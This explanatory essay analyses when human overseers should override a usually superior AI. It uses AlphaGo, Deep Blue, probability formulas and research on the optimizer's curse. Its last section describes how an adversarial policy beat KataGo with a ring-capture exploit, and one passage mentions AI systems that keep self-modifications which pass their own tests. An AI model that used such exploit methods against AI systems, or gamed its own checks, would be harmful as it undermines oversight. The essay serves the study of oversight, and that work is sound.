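# Deciding when to override an AI that is usually better than its overseer

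## What a surprising output can mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence gives a person or team, called the overseer, the power to accept, reject or delay what an AI system recommends or does. The overseer overrides the system by blocking its output or replacing it with their own choice. Deciding when to override is fairly easy while the overseer knows the task better than the system does, because most disagreements are then the system's mistakes. It becomes hard once there is a competence gap, which is the amount by which the system's average accuracy on a task exceeds the overseer's.

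Surprising outputs, those the overseer would have judged wrong or very unlikely before seeing them, are the difficult case. A system that is usually better will produce them when it has found something the overseer missed, but also when it fails on a case unlike those it has mastered. The overseer can't block them all without losing the benefit of the better system, or allow them all and still be a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, but it gives no test for when they should. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this requirement to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

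The match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 is a good case for studying the problem because it is unusually well documented. Professionals commented on the games live, the developers later released many of the program's estimates of its chances of winning, and stronger programs have since analyzed the same positions. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, developed by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won four of the five games against Lee, who held 18 world titles.

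Nobody at the board could override AlphaGo, but a professional player could have been given that power. Before the first game, such an overseer could not have been sure that AlphaGo was the stronger player, since Lee expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1 (NPR, 2016). After AlphaGo beat Lee, the best player of the decade, three times in a row, its superiority was hard to deny.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

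AlphaGo combined two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, with a search through possible continuations. One of these, the policy network, gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from human expert play, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how the network then improved by playing different versions of itself and learning from its mistakes.

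The value network takes a position and returns a number between −1 and 1, where 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each paired with the result of a game that the policy network had played against itself from that point. The number therefore estimates who will win if both sides keep playing as the policy network would. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) warns against taking it as a plain answer to who will win.

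The search combines the two networks. Starting from the current position, it extends one line of play at a time, evaluates the resulting position, and credits the evaluation to the moves that led there. It chooses which line to extend next based on how well each move has done so far and how probable the policy network rates it, and the probability counts for less as the search returns to the move more often. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has visited most. An improbable move can still be chosen if its early results are good, but the search may also barely explore it. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), describes the outcome as a choice of the move most likely to win the game, from among only the most promising paths.

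### Move 37 of game 2

In the second game, AlphaGo played Black, and move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one to press it toward the edge. Professionals usually play this move on the fourth line, because on the fifth it concedes a lot of territory along the side. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a reinforcement learning textbook, the move shocked spectators, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to answer it. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

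This move is the standard example of an insight, meaning a surprising output that is correct and better than what the overseer would have chosen. A professional with a veto would probably have blocked the move and made AlphaGo's position worse.

Hassabis has an interest in calling the move strong, because he runs the company that built AlphaGo. The win also proves little, since AlphaGo won other games in which it played nothing so odd. Better evidence comes from KataGo, a later and stronger Go program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviews the game with KataGo, which would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. But KataGo learned by much the same methods as AlphaGo, so their agreement could in principle reflect correlated errors, the mistakes that two systems, or a system and a person, tend to make on the same cases. Lee said the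 move itself changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought of as merely a machine calculating probabilities.

### Move 79 of game 4

In the fourth game, AlphaGo, again playing Black, held a strong position until Lee wedged a white stone into the centre at move 78. AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. Hassabis tweeted at the time that the program had not realised its error until move 87. He then explained that he meant only the value network's output, which NPR reported was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. Expert players also considered the moves in between poor, according to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a proposal for documenting how such systems behave and fail. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

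An overseer who relied on the estimate would have had no warning for eight moves, long enough to lose the game. This is a failure of calibration in one place. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so claims made at 90% should hold nine times in ten. A program can be well calibrated over thousands of games and still be badly off in a particular kind of position.

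*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the failure to a move so far outside the range of earlier game situations that AlphaGo could not evaluate its effect on the odds. Such a case is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the cases the system was trained and tested on. An off-distribution error is a mistake caused by that difference, and the system's stated confidence often does not drop when it makes one. AlphaGo's design makes this explanation plausible. The program spends little of its search on replies that its policy network rates as very improbable, and its value network estimates the odds on the assumption that both sides will play on as the policy network would. If the policy network rated White's strong follow-up moves as improbable, the value network would tend to overrate Black's chances.

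It remains a diagnosis after the fact, and the day after the game, senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand what had gone wrong. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, said at the press conference that because the program learns from self-play, it is hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur, according to the Korean news site beSUCCESS. He added that internal evaluations alone rarely expose such weaknesses. The developers were not strong enough at Go to probe for them either, so they faced the same competence gap as any overseer would. Much stronger Go programs built since then have also had blind spots.

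Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and it gave the same figure for Lee's move 78. Later analysis has upheld move 37 but not move 78. The figure measures how far a move departs from human habit, so an overseer could not have used it to tell which of the two moves was sound.

Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo probably did not work. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the top rank who commented on the match in English, called it "really brilliant" on the day, according to the match report *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) recounts that by the next day, after going through the variations, he was convinced that the move was unsound and had won only because it somehow prompted a fatal mistake. An amateur raised a similar doubt in the opening post of *Sedol's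 wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum thread from the day of the game, asking whether a reply one point away from AlphaGo's would have left Lee with nothing better than a ko (a fight of repeated captures) that he was unlikely to win. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78, which also suggests that the move was unsound.

If Black still had a good answer to move 78, an estimate of 70% was not absurd before AlphaGo replied. AlphaGo went wrong by choosing a bad reply and then not lowering its estimate. The ground truth, meaning the correct answer whether or not anyone can yet find it, may also take a long time to emerge. Redmond needed a day to reverse his verdict, even though he could study the position at leisure.

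### The exchange in game 5

One case, from the fifth game, was never settled. The fullest account is by Fan Hui, a professional who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and later analysed this match with access to AlphaGo's data. His *Game 5* gives AlphaGo, playing White, an estimated 56% chance of winning at move 26. A fight then broke out on the left. By move 57, many live commentators had found a continuation that would put Black in trouble, and Fan thought the game would have ended there if the white stones had escaped. Instead, AlphaGo played a different move 58, Black answered with 59, and AlphaGo's group died.

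To a human observer this looked like game 4 again, but Fan checked the data and found that the estimate had barely changed. At move 60 AlphaGo took a large point at the bottom of the board. This move would have failed earlier, but it now worked because Black's refutation would have brought the dead white stones back to life. The estimate rose past 70% by move 68 and reached 92% at move 144. Lee resigned at move 280.

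Verdicts on the exchange stayed mixed. Fan calls it foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, but he judges that White was by no means behind afterwards and concedes that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. Redmond thought on the day that move 48, in the same fight, looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. In the match report, Hassabis left open whether an early move of AlphaGo's was an error or an effective novelty. The result does not settle the matter, because Lee's own play contributed to it. Fan believes that Lee's unexpected gains on the left made him overconfident, and that this was the main reason he retreated at move 79 when he should have pushed out into the centre. Pushing out would have kept the outcome uncertain.

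The steady estimate does not settle the question either. In game 4 the estimate also held steady after a bad move, when it should have changed. Fan could tell the games apart because he could review both from start to finish. Garlock (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* that DeepMind released his commentaries only in September 2016. An overseer at move 58 would have seen a dead group and an unchanged estimate.

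Human judges may misread such moves partly because AlphaGo pursued a different objective from the one they had in mind. It maximised its chance of winning and gave no weight to the margin. Suppose one move has a 95% chance of winning by twenty points and another has a 97% chance of winning by half a point. AlphaGo plays the second, which looks like a mistake to a spectator who counts territory, because it gives up nineteen and a half points.

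Go programs play "slack moves", which give up points the program does not need, often enough to distort error statistics. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) counts any move that loses more than three points as an error. By that measure, human players err on about 5% of their moves, while the programs' error rate climbs beyond 25–30% late in the game, although the programs are far stronger. The paper attributes this partly to slack moves. While the game is still close, the programs' error rate stays low and steady.

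The same objective leads to a different kind of odd move when the program is losing. In comments on game 4 that appeared in 9to5Google, Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University, pointed out that once every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, a program like AlphaGo turns to moves that would turn the game around unless the opponent finds the one right answer. These moves look desperate to a human, but they follow directly from what the program maximises.

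AlphaGo's objective of maximising its chance of winning seems to excuse the exchange in game 5 only in part. The objective explains slack moves in positions that are already safely won, but AlphaGo's chance of winning was 56% or somewhat above, so its position was not safe. If saving the group would have decided the game, the program should have saved it. The objective gave the stones no value in themselves, which explains why AlphaGo could give them up, but whether it got enough in return is still an open question.

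### Deep Blue's 44th move

A surprising output may simply come from a bug. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a match in New York against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue had a lost position, and on its 44th move a bug made it play a rook move that lost at once. The statistician Nate Silver gave a popular account of what followed in a book, and the University of Houston's radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity retells it. In this account, Kasparov puzzled over the move that evening and decided that such a strange blunder must be a sign of extraordinarily deep calculation.

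The bug is well attested by two of the people who built the machine. Murray Campbell told the radio producer Stephanie Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been calculating a move to prolong the game and at the last second switched to a different one, which he called random. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu's memoir *Behind Deep Blue*, the program was going to play 44...Rf5 but played 44...Rd1 instead. A smaller version of the machine had already lost a pawn in a training game because of the same bug. In the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the computer chess programmer Robert Hyatt first called the story nonsense, then accepted the bug after another member quoted the relevant pages of Hsu's book. In the quoted passage, a colleague fixes the bug that same night, while Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*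 (2014), which draws on the same book, puts the repair after game four. The quoted passage is more reliable, since it is direct.

The evidence about Kasparov's reaction is much weaker. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up trying to find the logic of the move, but he presented its effect on Kasparov's play as his own theory and said he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard passed on a flat denial in the same programme. Kasparov says in his 2017 book, which *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) reviews, that he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when they are losing. Hyatt also continued to regard the psychological half of the story as idle speculation. Nautilus, citing Hsu's memoir, reports that outside analysts disagreed over whether the move was weak or obliquely strategic, so some experts may well have looked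 for depth where there was none, but it is unproven that Kasparov did.

Kasparov's denial is easier to believe because he admits to a similar mistake in the next game. In that game, Deep Blue played a quiet, strong move instead of a queen attack that most programs of the day would have chosen to win a pawn or two. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) found that engines of 2015 made the same choice. The move badly shook Kasparov. Deep Blue later made a real error with its king, which gave him a way to draw, according to the analysis in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014). He resigned without looking for it. In Greengard's account, Kasparov assumed that the computer would never have allowed such a chance. Hannah Fry's *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?* quotes him as saying that he had wrongly assumed moves that were surprising for a computer were also objectively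 strong. He lost half a point because one strong, surprising move had led him to trust the moves that followed.

### What follows for an override

These games illustrate four explanations for a surprising output: insight, off-distribution error, a different objective and plain malfunction. The list is not exhaustive. Deep Blue's king move in game 2 was an ordinary error, the kind any imperfect system occasionally makes in familiar situations. But these four matter most to an overseer because they all look wrong in the same way, yet each calls for a different response.

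If the output is an insight, overriding it does harm, and the harm grows with the competence gap. If it is an off-distribution error, overriding it helps as long as the overseer's own choice is sound. The system's next outputs are also suspect after such an error. AlphaGo, for example, kept playing badly for several moves after move 79. If the system has a different objective, its output may be entirely right for that objective, and the overseer has to decide whether that objective is the one that matters. In Go, a slack move that gives up points without risking the win is a loss only to a player who cares about the margin.

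A malfunction is different because the output does not come from the process that earned the system its reputation. Deep Blue's record against grandmasters was no evidence for 44...Rd1, because the calculation behind that record had produced a different move. Checking the log might have been enough to catch the malfunction, and is far less work than judging the move on its merits.

In the other cases, the overseer needs evidence beyond the output and the estimate that comes with it. One source is a consistency check, which tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true. For example, at move 79 of game 4, an overseer could have had AlphaGo play both sides for the next ten moves and then read its estimate again. A sharp fall would have shown that something was wrong with the first estimate. But the same policy network would have chosen White's moves, and it might have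 missed Lee's follow-up again.

Any such check takes time, so the overseer has to hold, which means delaying action on an output while checking it further. In Seoul there was some time for this. Each player had two hours, and shortly before the exchange in game 5 AlphaGo still had 1 hour and 34 minutes left.

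## Estimating the odds before examining the case

An overseer who has just seen a surprising output often knows more about past cases than about this one. Before examining the case, they can use the system's record and their own to estimate how likely the system is to be right. This estimate is only a starting point, but it shows how much evidence they would need to justify an override.

### Who is right when the two disagree

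Take a two-way choice, such as whether or not a patient has cancer. If the system and the overseer give different answers, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the system's accuracy and h the overseer's, and suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to fail on the cases the overseer gets wrong than on any others. The system is then right and the overseer wrong in a share a(1 − h) of all cases, and the reverse happens in a share h(1 − a). Given a disagreement, the chance that the system is right is

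a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

If a system is right 99% of the time and its overseer is right 80% of the time, they will disagree in 206 of 1,000 cases. The system is right in 198 of those, or 96%, and the overseer in 8. If the system's accuracy is only 90%, it is right in 180 disagreements and the overseer in 80, so the system's share falls to 69%. The overseer is wrong in nearly every dispute with the 99% system, despite being right four times in five overall, because the two agree on almost all the cases the overseer gets right. Overseers may find this hard to believe.

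Part of this result holds even without independence. Cases that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so the share of cases that only the system gets right exceeds the share that only the overseer gets right by exactly a − h. In a two-way choice, the more accurate of the two is therefore right in most disagreements, and independence affects only the size of that majority. An overseer who knows the share d of cases in which the two disagree can calculate how often the system is right in those cases as ½ + (a − h)/(2d), without assuming independence.

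When an AI and an expert disagree, the odds can heavily favor the AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics research calculations for which experts had supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the team went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in all these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution relied on some play on the terms of the question. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 scored only 21 on the same problems, so an expert who disagreed with it was usually right. Because the re-examination started from disagreements, it could not have exposed an error that Astra and an expert shared.

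An overseer and an AI can seem to disagree when they don't. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, counts an apparent error against the model only if the question is well posed and the reference solution is correct. Sometimes the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer written in a different but equivalent form, and sometimes the question or the reference solution was defective. An overseer should likewise check that the AI answered the same question they did, and that its answer isn't theirs in another notation.

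### Where the two accuracies come from

The formula is only as accurate as its inputs. The system's measured accuracy depends on the answer key, which people write. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) selected vision benchmark images because models fail on them and found, by human labelling, that 41% had the wrong label. A score based on such labels will tend to understate how good the system is. A score can also go out of date when the cases change while the system stays the same.

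The overseer's own accuracy is probably harder to estimate. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, cite a long line of research in which experts overrate their own judgment. After a system makes an error, experts may also be wrongly confident that they would have avoided it. This overconfidence can greatly distort the odds. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and an overseer who is right 80% of the time believes they are right 95% of the time. Using the formula, they will calculate a 32% chance that the system is right when they disagree, but the true figure is 69%. They will then routinely override the system and make things worse. It is safer to measure the overseer's accuracy, which they can do by writing down their answers before they see the system's.

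The odds also depend on which answer each side gave. Lehner and Yeo illustrate their method with invented numbers for cancer screening, in which a fifth of the patients have cancer. They compare the diagnosis a clinician makes with AI to the one the same clinician would have made alone. The two differ in 19.5% of cases, and the diagnosis made with AI is right in 59% of those. But the AI's changes from "cancer" to "no cancer" are right 90% of the time, while its changes from "no cancer" to "cancer" are right only 26% of the time. Most of the disputed patients are healthy because most patients are. Any uncommon condition will produce the same pattern, so an overseer should use separate records for each kind of answer where they exist. A false alarm may still do far less harm than a missed cancer.

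### Allowing for unfamiliar cases

A system that is right 99% of the time on familiar cases may do much worse on off-distribution ones. Suppose that 2% of cases are off-distribution, and that on these the system's accuracy falls to 60% while the overseer's stays at 80%. One might expect a disagreement between the two to be a strong hint that the case is off-distribution.

A disagreement between the system and its overseer is only weak evidence that a case is off-distribution. They disagree on 20.6% of familiar cases and 44% of off-distribution cases, so a disagreement raises the chance that the case is off-distribution from 2% to about 4%. The overseer is usually right in these off-distribution disagreements, since the system is right in only 27% of them. But the other 96% of disagreements involve familiar cases, where the system is nearly always right, so the system is right in 93% of all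 disagreements.

The overseer is more likely to be right only if the chance that the case is off-distribution, before taking the disagreement into account, is above about 49%. At that point the system's average accuracy, 0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.60, falls to the overseer's 80%. Taking the disagreement into account raises the 49% to 67%. The threshold is lower if the system does worse on off-distribution cases. With an accuracy of only 10% on those cases, it would be about 21%, still ten times the assumed base rate. The threshold is higher if the overseer also does worse on off-distribution cases, which seems likely in many fields.

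An overseer can't infer from a disagreement alone that the case is beyond the system's abilities. They need some separate sign that the case is unusual.

### When there are many possible answers

In Go, or in a physics calculation, the system and its overseer can both be wrong and still disagree. Let a be the probability that the system is right and h the probability that the overseer is. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they disagree in a share 1 − ah of all cases, and the system is right in a(1 − h)/(1 − ah) of those disagreements.

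| System's accuracy | Overseer's accuracy | System right | Overseer right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 40% | 10% | 38% | 6% | 56% |

The odds between the system and the overseer are the same as in a two-way choice, but now the system can be probably wrong and still be more likely to be right than the overseer. In the last row, which might describe a very hard research problem, the system's answer fails more often than not, but an overseer who replaces it with their own is right far less often. An overseer who doubts the output in such a case has reason to hold if there is time, or to reject both answers if doing nothing is safe, but not to prefer their own answer.

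Some tasks also have several acceptable answers. Two good players may choose different but equally strong moves, in which case an override neither helps nor harms.

### Why surprising choices go wrong more often than average

So far we have assumed that the system is equally accurate on ordinary and surprising outputs. This overstates its accuracy on surprising outputs if it works by estimating the value of many options and choosing the one with the highest estimate.

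Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. For example, if three options are worth the same and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though a simulation error led the original paper to overstate how fast. According to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), when the true values are 1 apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the average overestimate is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

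The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes an estimate too optimistic but doesn't imply a bad decision. If the system knows nothing else about the options and can estimate them all equally well, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The choice gets worse when some options are harder to estimate than others. Unfamiliar options are usually harder to estimate, and they are the ones that will surprise an overseer.

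Suppose a system can choose a familiar option, known to be worth 0, or one of nine unfamiliar options, each actually worth −1. Its estimates of the unfamiliar options are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate has a 69% chance of falling below 0, so the chance that all nine do is 0.69⁹, or about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the system picks an unfamiliar option and loses 1, and its estimate for that option averages about +2.

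Every unfamiliar option in this example is bad, so choosing one can never be an insight. Suppose instead that their true values vary around the same average of −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the winner has an estimate of +2, which is 3 above that average. Noise accounts for four fifths of the variance in the estimates (4 out of 1 + 4), so on average only a fifth of the 3 points is real, and the option's expected value is −0.4. It has about a one in three chance of being better than the familiar option. An overseer who blocked every such choice would gain on average, but would also block the insights. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting estimates downward in this way before choosing, as a standard step they call "disciplined skepticism". If the system already does this properly, the overseer has no reason to do it again.

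More options make the problem worse, although slowly. The highest of N independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 averages at most the square root of 2 log N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this classical bound to AI systems that write many answers and submit the one with the best score. With 1,000 unfamiliar options in place of nine, all worth −1 as before, the highest estimate would average about +5.5. The paper proposes pessimistic selection, which lowers the scores of uncertain candidates before the system chooses.

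Even a single option can be overrated if the system acts on it only when it looks good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that test well. If a change does one unit of harm and the test's error has a standard deviation of one unit, the change passes only 16% of the time, but when it does, the test has overrated it by 1.53 units on average. An overseer is in a similar position when a surprising output reaches them only because it passed the system's own test.

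Better data doesn't always help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that fits past results almost perfectly and still recommends a worthless treatment. The past treatments are spread evenly over a range, and the model fits a straight line to their outcomes. The line is highest at the top of the range, so the model recommends the treatment there, where the real benefit is zero. Its average error is tiny because it is wrong in only a small part of the range, but searching for the maximum selects a treatment from that part. A search for the best option can therefore turn a familiar problem into an off-distribution case.

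AlphaGo had some protection against this. Its policy network gave unusual moves low probabilities, which worked much like Smith and Winkler's skepticism, and re-evaluation during the search averaged out some of the noise. Move 37 was chosen despite its low probability and after repeated re-evaluation. But re-evaluation doesn't help if the value network misvalues a whole type of position, because the search then repeats the same error at every step.

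### The record that matters

The overseer should ask how often the system has been right when its output surprised them. Overall accuracy can be a poor guide, since a system can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong on half of its rare surprising outputs.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) reaches a similar rule by another route. When an advisor disagrees, he argues, one should estimate one's chance of being right as one would have before working through the question, supposing that the two would disagree in circumstances like these. The rule covers advisors who are better than oneself as well as equals. The circumstances include how absurd the advisor's answer seems. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably trust their own figure,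 because answers that looked so absurd have mostly been wrong in the past.

But that depends on how earlier disputes turned out. Elga adds a version in which each friend finds the other's answer insane, but each has had to concede about half of their earlier disputes of this kind. Then neither has any reason to favour their own answer. Professional commentators who took move 37 for a mistake were in an even weaker position, because their sense of what looks absurd came from games between humans.

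Elga also explains why an overseer has to base the record on the ground truth rather than on the disagreements themselves. If they assume in each dispute that they were probably right, then after enough disputes they will be confident that they are the better judge, without having checked a single result. Elga calls this absurd, and it is absurd even if they are the better judge.

A system's record on surprising outputs is short, because such outputs are rare and the ground truth can be slow to arrive. If a system was right in 26 of 40 surprising outputs, its observed success rate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. An overseer can conclude from such a record that surprising outputs deserve a check, but can hardly tell from it whether to override the system if the check is inconclusive.

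### When the system and the overseer share information

The system's errors and the overseer's are seldom independent, because both work from much of the same evidence. A blurred X-ray can mislead both a radiologist and an AI. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the overseer 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 2% of cases, they would disagree in 26%, and the system would be right in 69% of those disagreements. If shared evidence raises the share of cases where both are wrong to 6%, they disagree in only 18% of cases, and the system is right in 78% of those. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because the two are wrong in 7% of the cases where they agree, up from 3%.

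*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much agreement between a doctor and an AI can raise the probability of a diagnosis. A disease affects one patient in a thousand, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1% if the flags are independent given the patient's true state. If the AI only repeats what the doctor saw, the probability stays at 6.5%.

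The model treats evidence as a pool of separate cues about an unknown quantity. The human and the AI each see some of the cues and average them. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. People often ignore the overlap and treat the AI's opinion as new evidence, so they count the shared cues twice. In the model, a person who does this still benefits from any AI if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI makes their judgment worse if the overlap is above one half.

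A strong AI, however, does better alone than with this person's help. In the model, strength means precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. In one example, the overlap is two thirds and the human's cues are worth as much as the background knowledge that everyone starts with. The human who combines both opinions then beats both the AI and the unaided human only if the AI's precision is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times the human's. An overseer facing a large competence gap is well outside that range, and would do better to leave the output alone than to move it toward their own opinion.

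An overseer who allowed for the overlap correctly would avoid all of this. In the model, seeing the AI's answer never makes such an overseer's judgment worse, and the weight they should give their own answer depends on the cues they have that the AI lacks. If the AI has all of their cues and more, that weight is zero.

This conclusion assumes that both sides make perfect use of the cues they have. In Go, AlphaGo saw every stone that Lee saw, so under the model, a human overseer would have no say. But AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 was in evaluating the position, and a player seeing the same board could in principle have caught it. Overlap in information is a good reason to doubt that the overseer knows something the system doesn't, but it is weaker evidence that the system has reasoned correctly.

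### The broken leg

Sometimes the overseer has information the system lacks. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the standard example, from psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. According to an actuarial table, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for the leg, and anyone who knows about it should put the chance that he goes near zero.

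The disagreement formula shows how strong such private knowledge has to be. If the system is 99% accurate and the overseer 80%, the odds are 198 to 8, or about 25 to 1, in favour of the system. A new fact makes the overseer the more likely to be right only if it is at least 25 times as likely to turn up when the overseer is right as when the system is. If the system is 90% accurate, a factor of a little over 2 is enough. A broken leg easily meets both thresholds, while a doctor's feeling that a patient looks unwell might meet the lower one.

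Meehl used the example to concede a point to the clinicians, but he still thought they should usually follow the table. The evidence since then has mostly supported him. Recht cites a meta-analysis of 136 predictions in which mechanical rules clearly beat clinicians in 46% and roughly tied in 48%, while clinicians were clearly better in less than 6%. In another, of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

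Recht argues that this outcome follows almost by definition from the terms of the contest. The question has a few possible answers, both sides get the same machine-readable data, and only the average score counts. Under those terms, the best strategy is to predict from the success rates of similar past cases, which is what a good statistical rule does. The terms exclude cases where the overseer has a fact that the system was not given, so the meta-analyses can't show how well people use such facts. But the meta-analyses suggest that an overseer with no such fact should be slow to override.

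Elga's paper describes how to use private knowledge without discarding the system's prediction. Someone who has secretly been seeding the clouds and hears a good forecaster give a 5% chance of rain should adopt the estimate she would give if she knew about the seeding. With many AI systems, an overseer can get this revised estimate by adding the missing fact to the input and running the system again. If the system can't accept the fact as input, as with Meehl's table, the overseer has to make the adjustment themselves.

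Overseers may also mistake an ordinary case for a broken-leg exception. Meehl recommended counting how often clinicians are right when they insist "This one is different", and ignoring the claim if that rate is still below the table's. Overseers can test themselves the same way by recording what makes a case different, and what they expect to follow from it, before they learn the outcome.

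## Checking whether the case is unlike those the system has mastered

A system's average accuracy depends on which cases come up and how often. Suppose a Go program outplays every human except when one odd feature appears on the board, which happens in one game in ten thousand. The program always misjudges this feature, but that barely lowers its rating, so nobody will find the flaw by studying the rating. In those few games, a much weaker overseer may judge the position better than the program does.

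Such a game is hard to recognise. In the earlier example, where 2% of cases were off-distribution, a warning sign would have to be about 47 times as common in those cases as in familiar ones before the overseer was more likely to be right in a disagreement. A sign that appears in 94% of off-distribution cases and 2% of familiar ones would barely meet that threshold. Few signs are that reliable. The best-studied candidate for such a sign is a shape on a Go board.

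### How a weak player beats a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from its defeats, while the adversary started from random play and learned from about a million games. When the adversary searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own policy network, which the team could run on any position without access to its internal settings. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it started to win. The team then let KataGo search more and more deeply. Training the adversary used 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

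An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which found a weakness in KataGo's play itself.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, called its liberties. The adversary first places a small, apparently dead group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside. Once the ring can no longer escape, the adversary fills its liberties and captures it, taking enough stones to decide the game.

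In one game the team analysed, the adversary began its inner group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary won all of its 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of another 1,000 when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. The team estimates that KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 steps. In matches of 50 games each, the adversary still won 82% at one million steps and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Deeper search therefore lowers the adversary's win rate, but slowly. The team also gave KataGo a billion steps to find a saving move in five positions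 from games it had lost at one million steps, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to most amateurs. It ranked at the level of a novice on a public Go server, and one of the paper's authors, also a novice, beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest on the server at the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The attack also worked against several other Go programs.

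### Why an ordinary player can see the danger

A human player judges a large group by tracing its stones and counting the liberties. Whether the stones form a ring or a line doesn't affect the count, but it does affect how KataGo's network evaluates the group. Wang and colleagues took a position with a doomed ring and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This moved the score by at most a point and did not change the best moves or any group's liberties, but the evaluations of many KataGo networks shifted dramatically.

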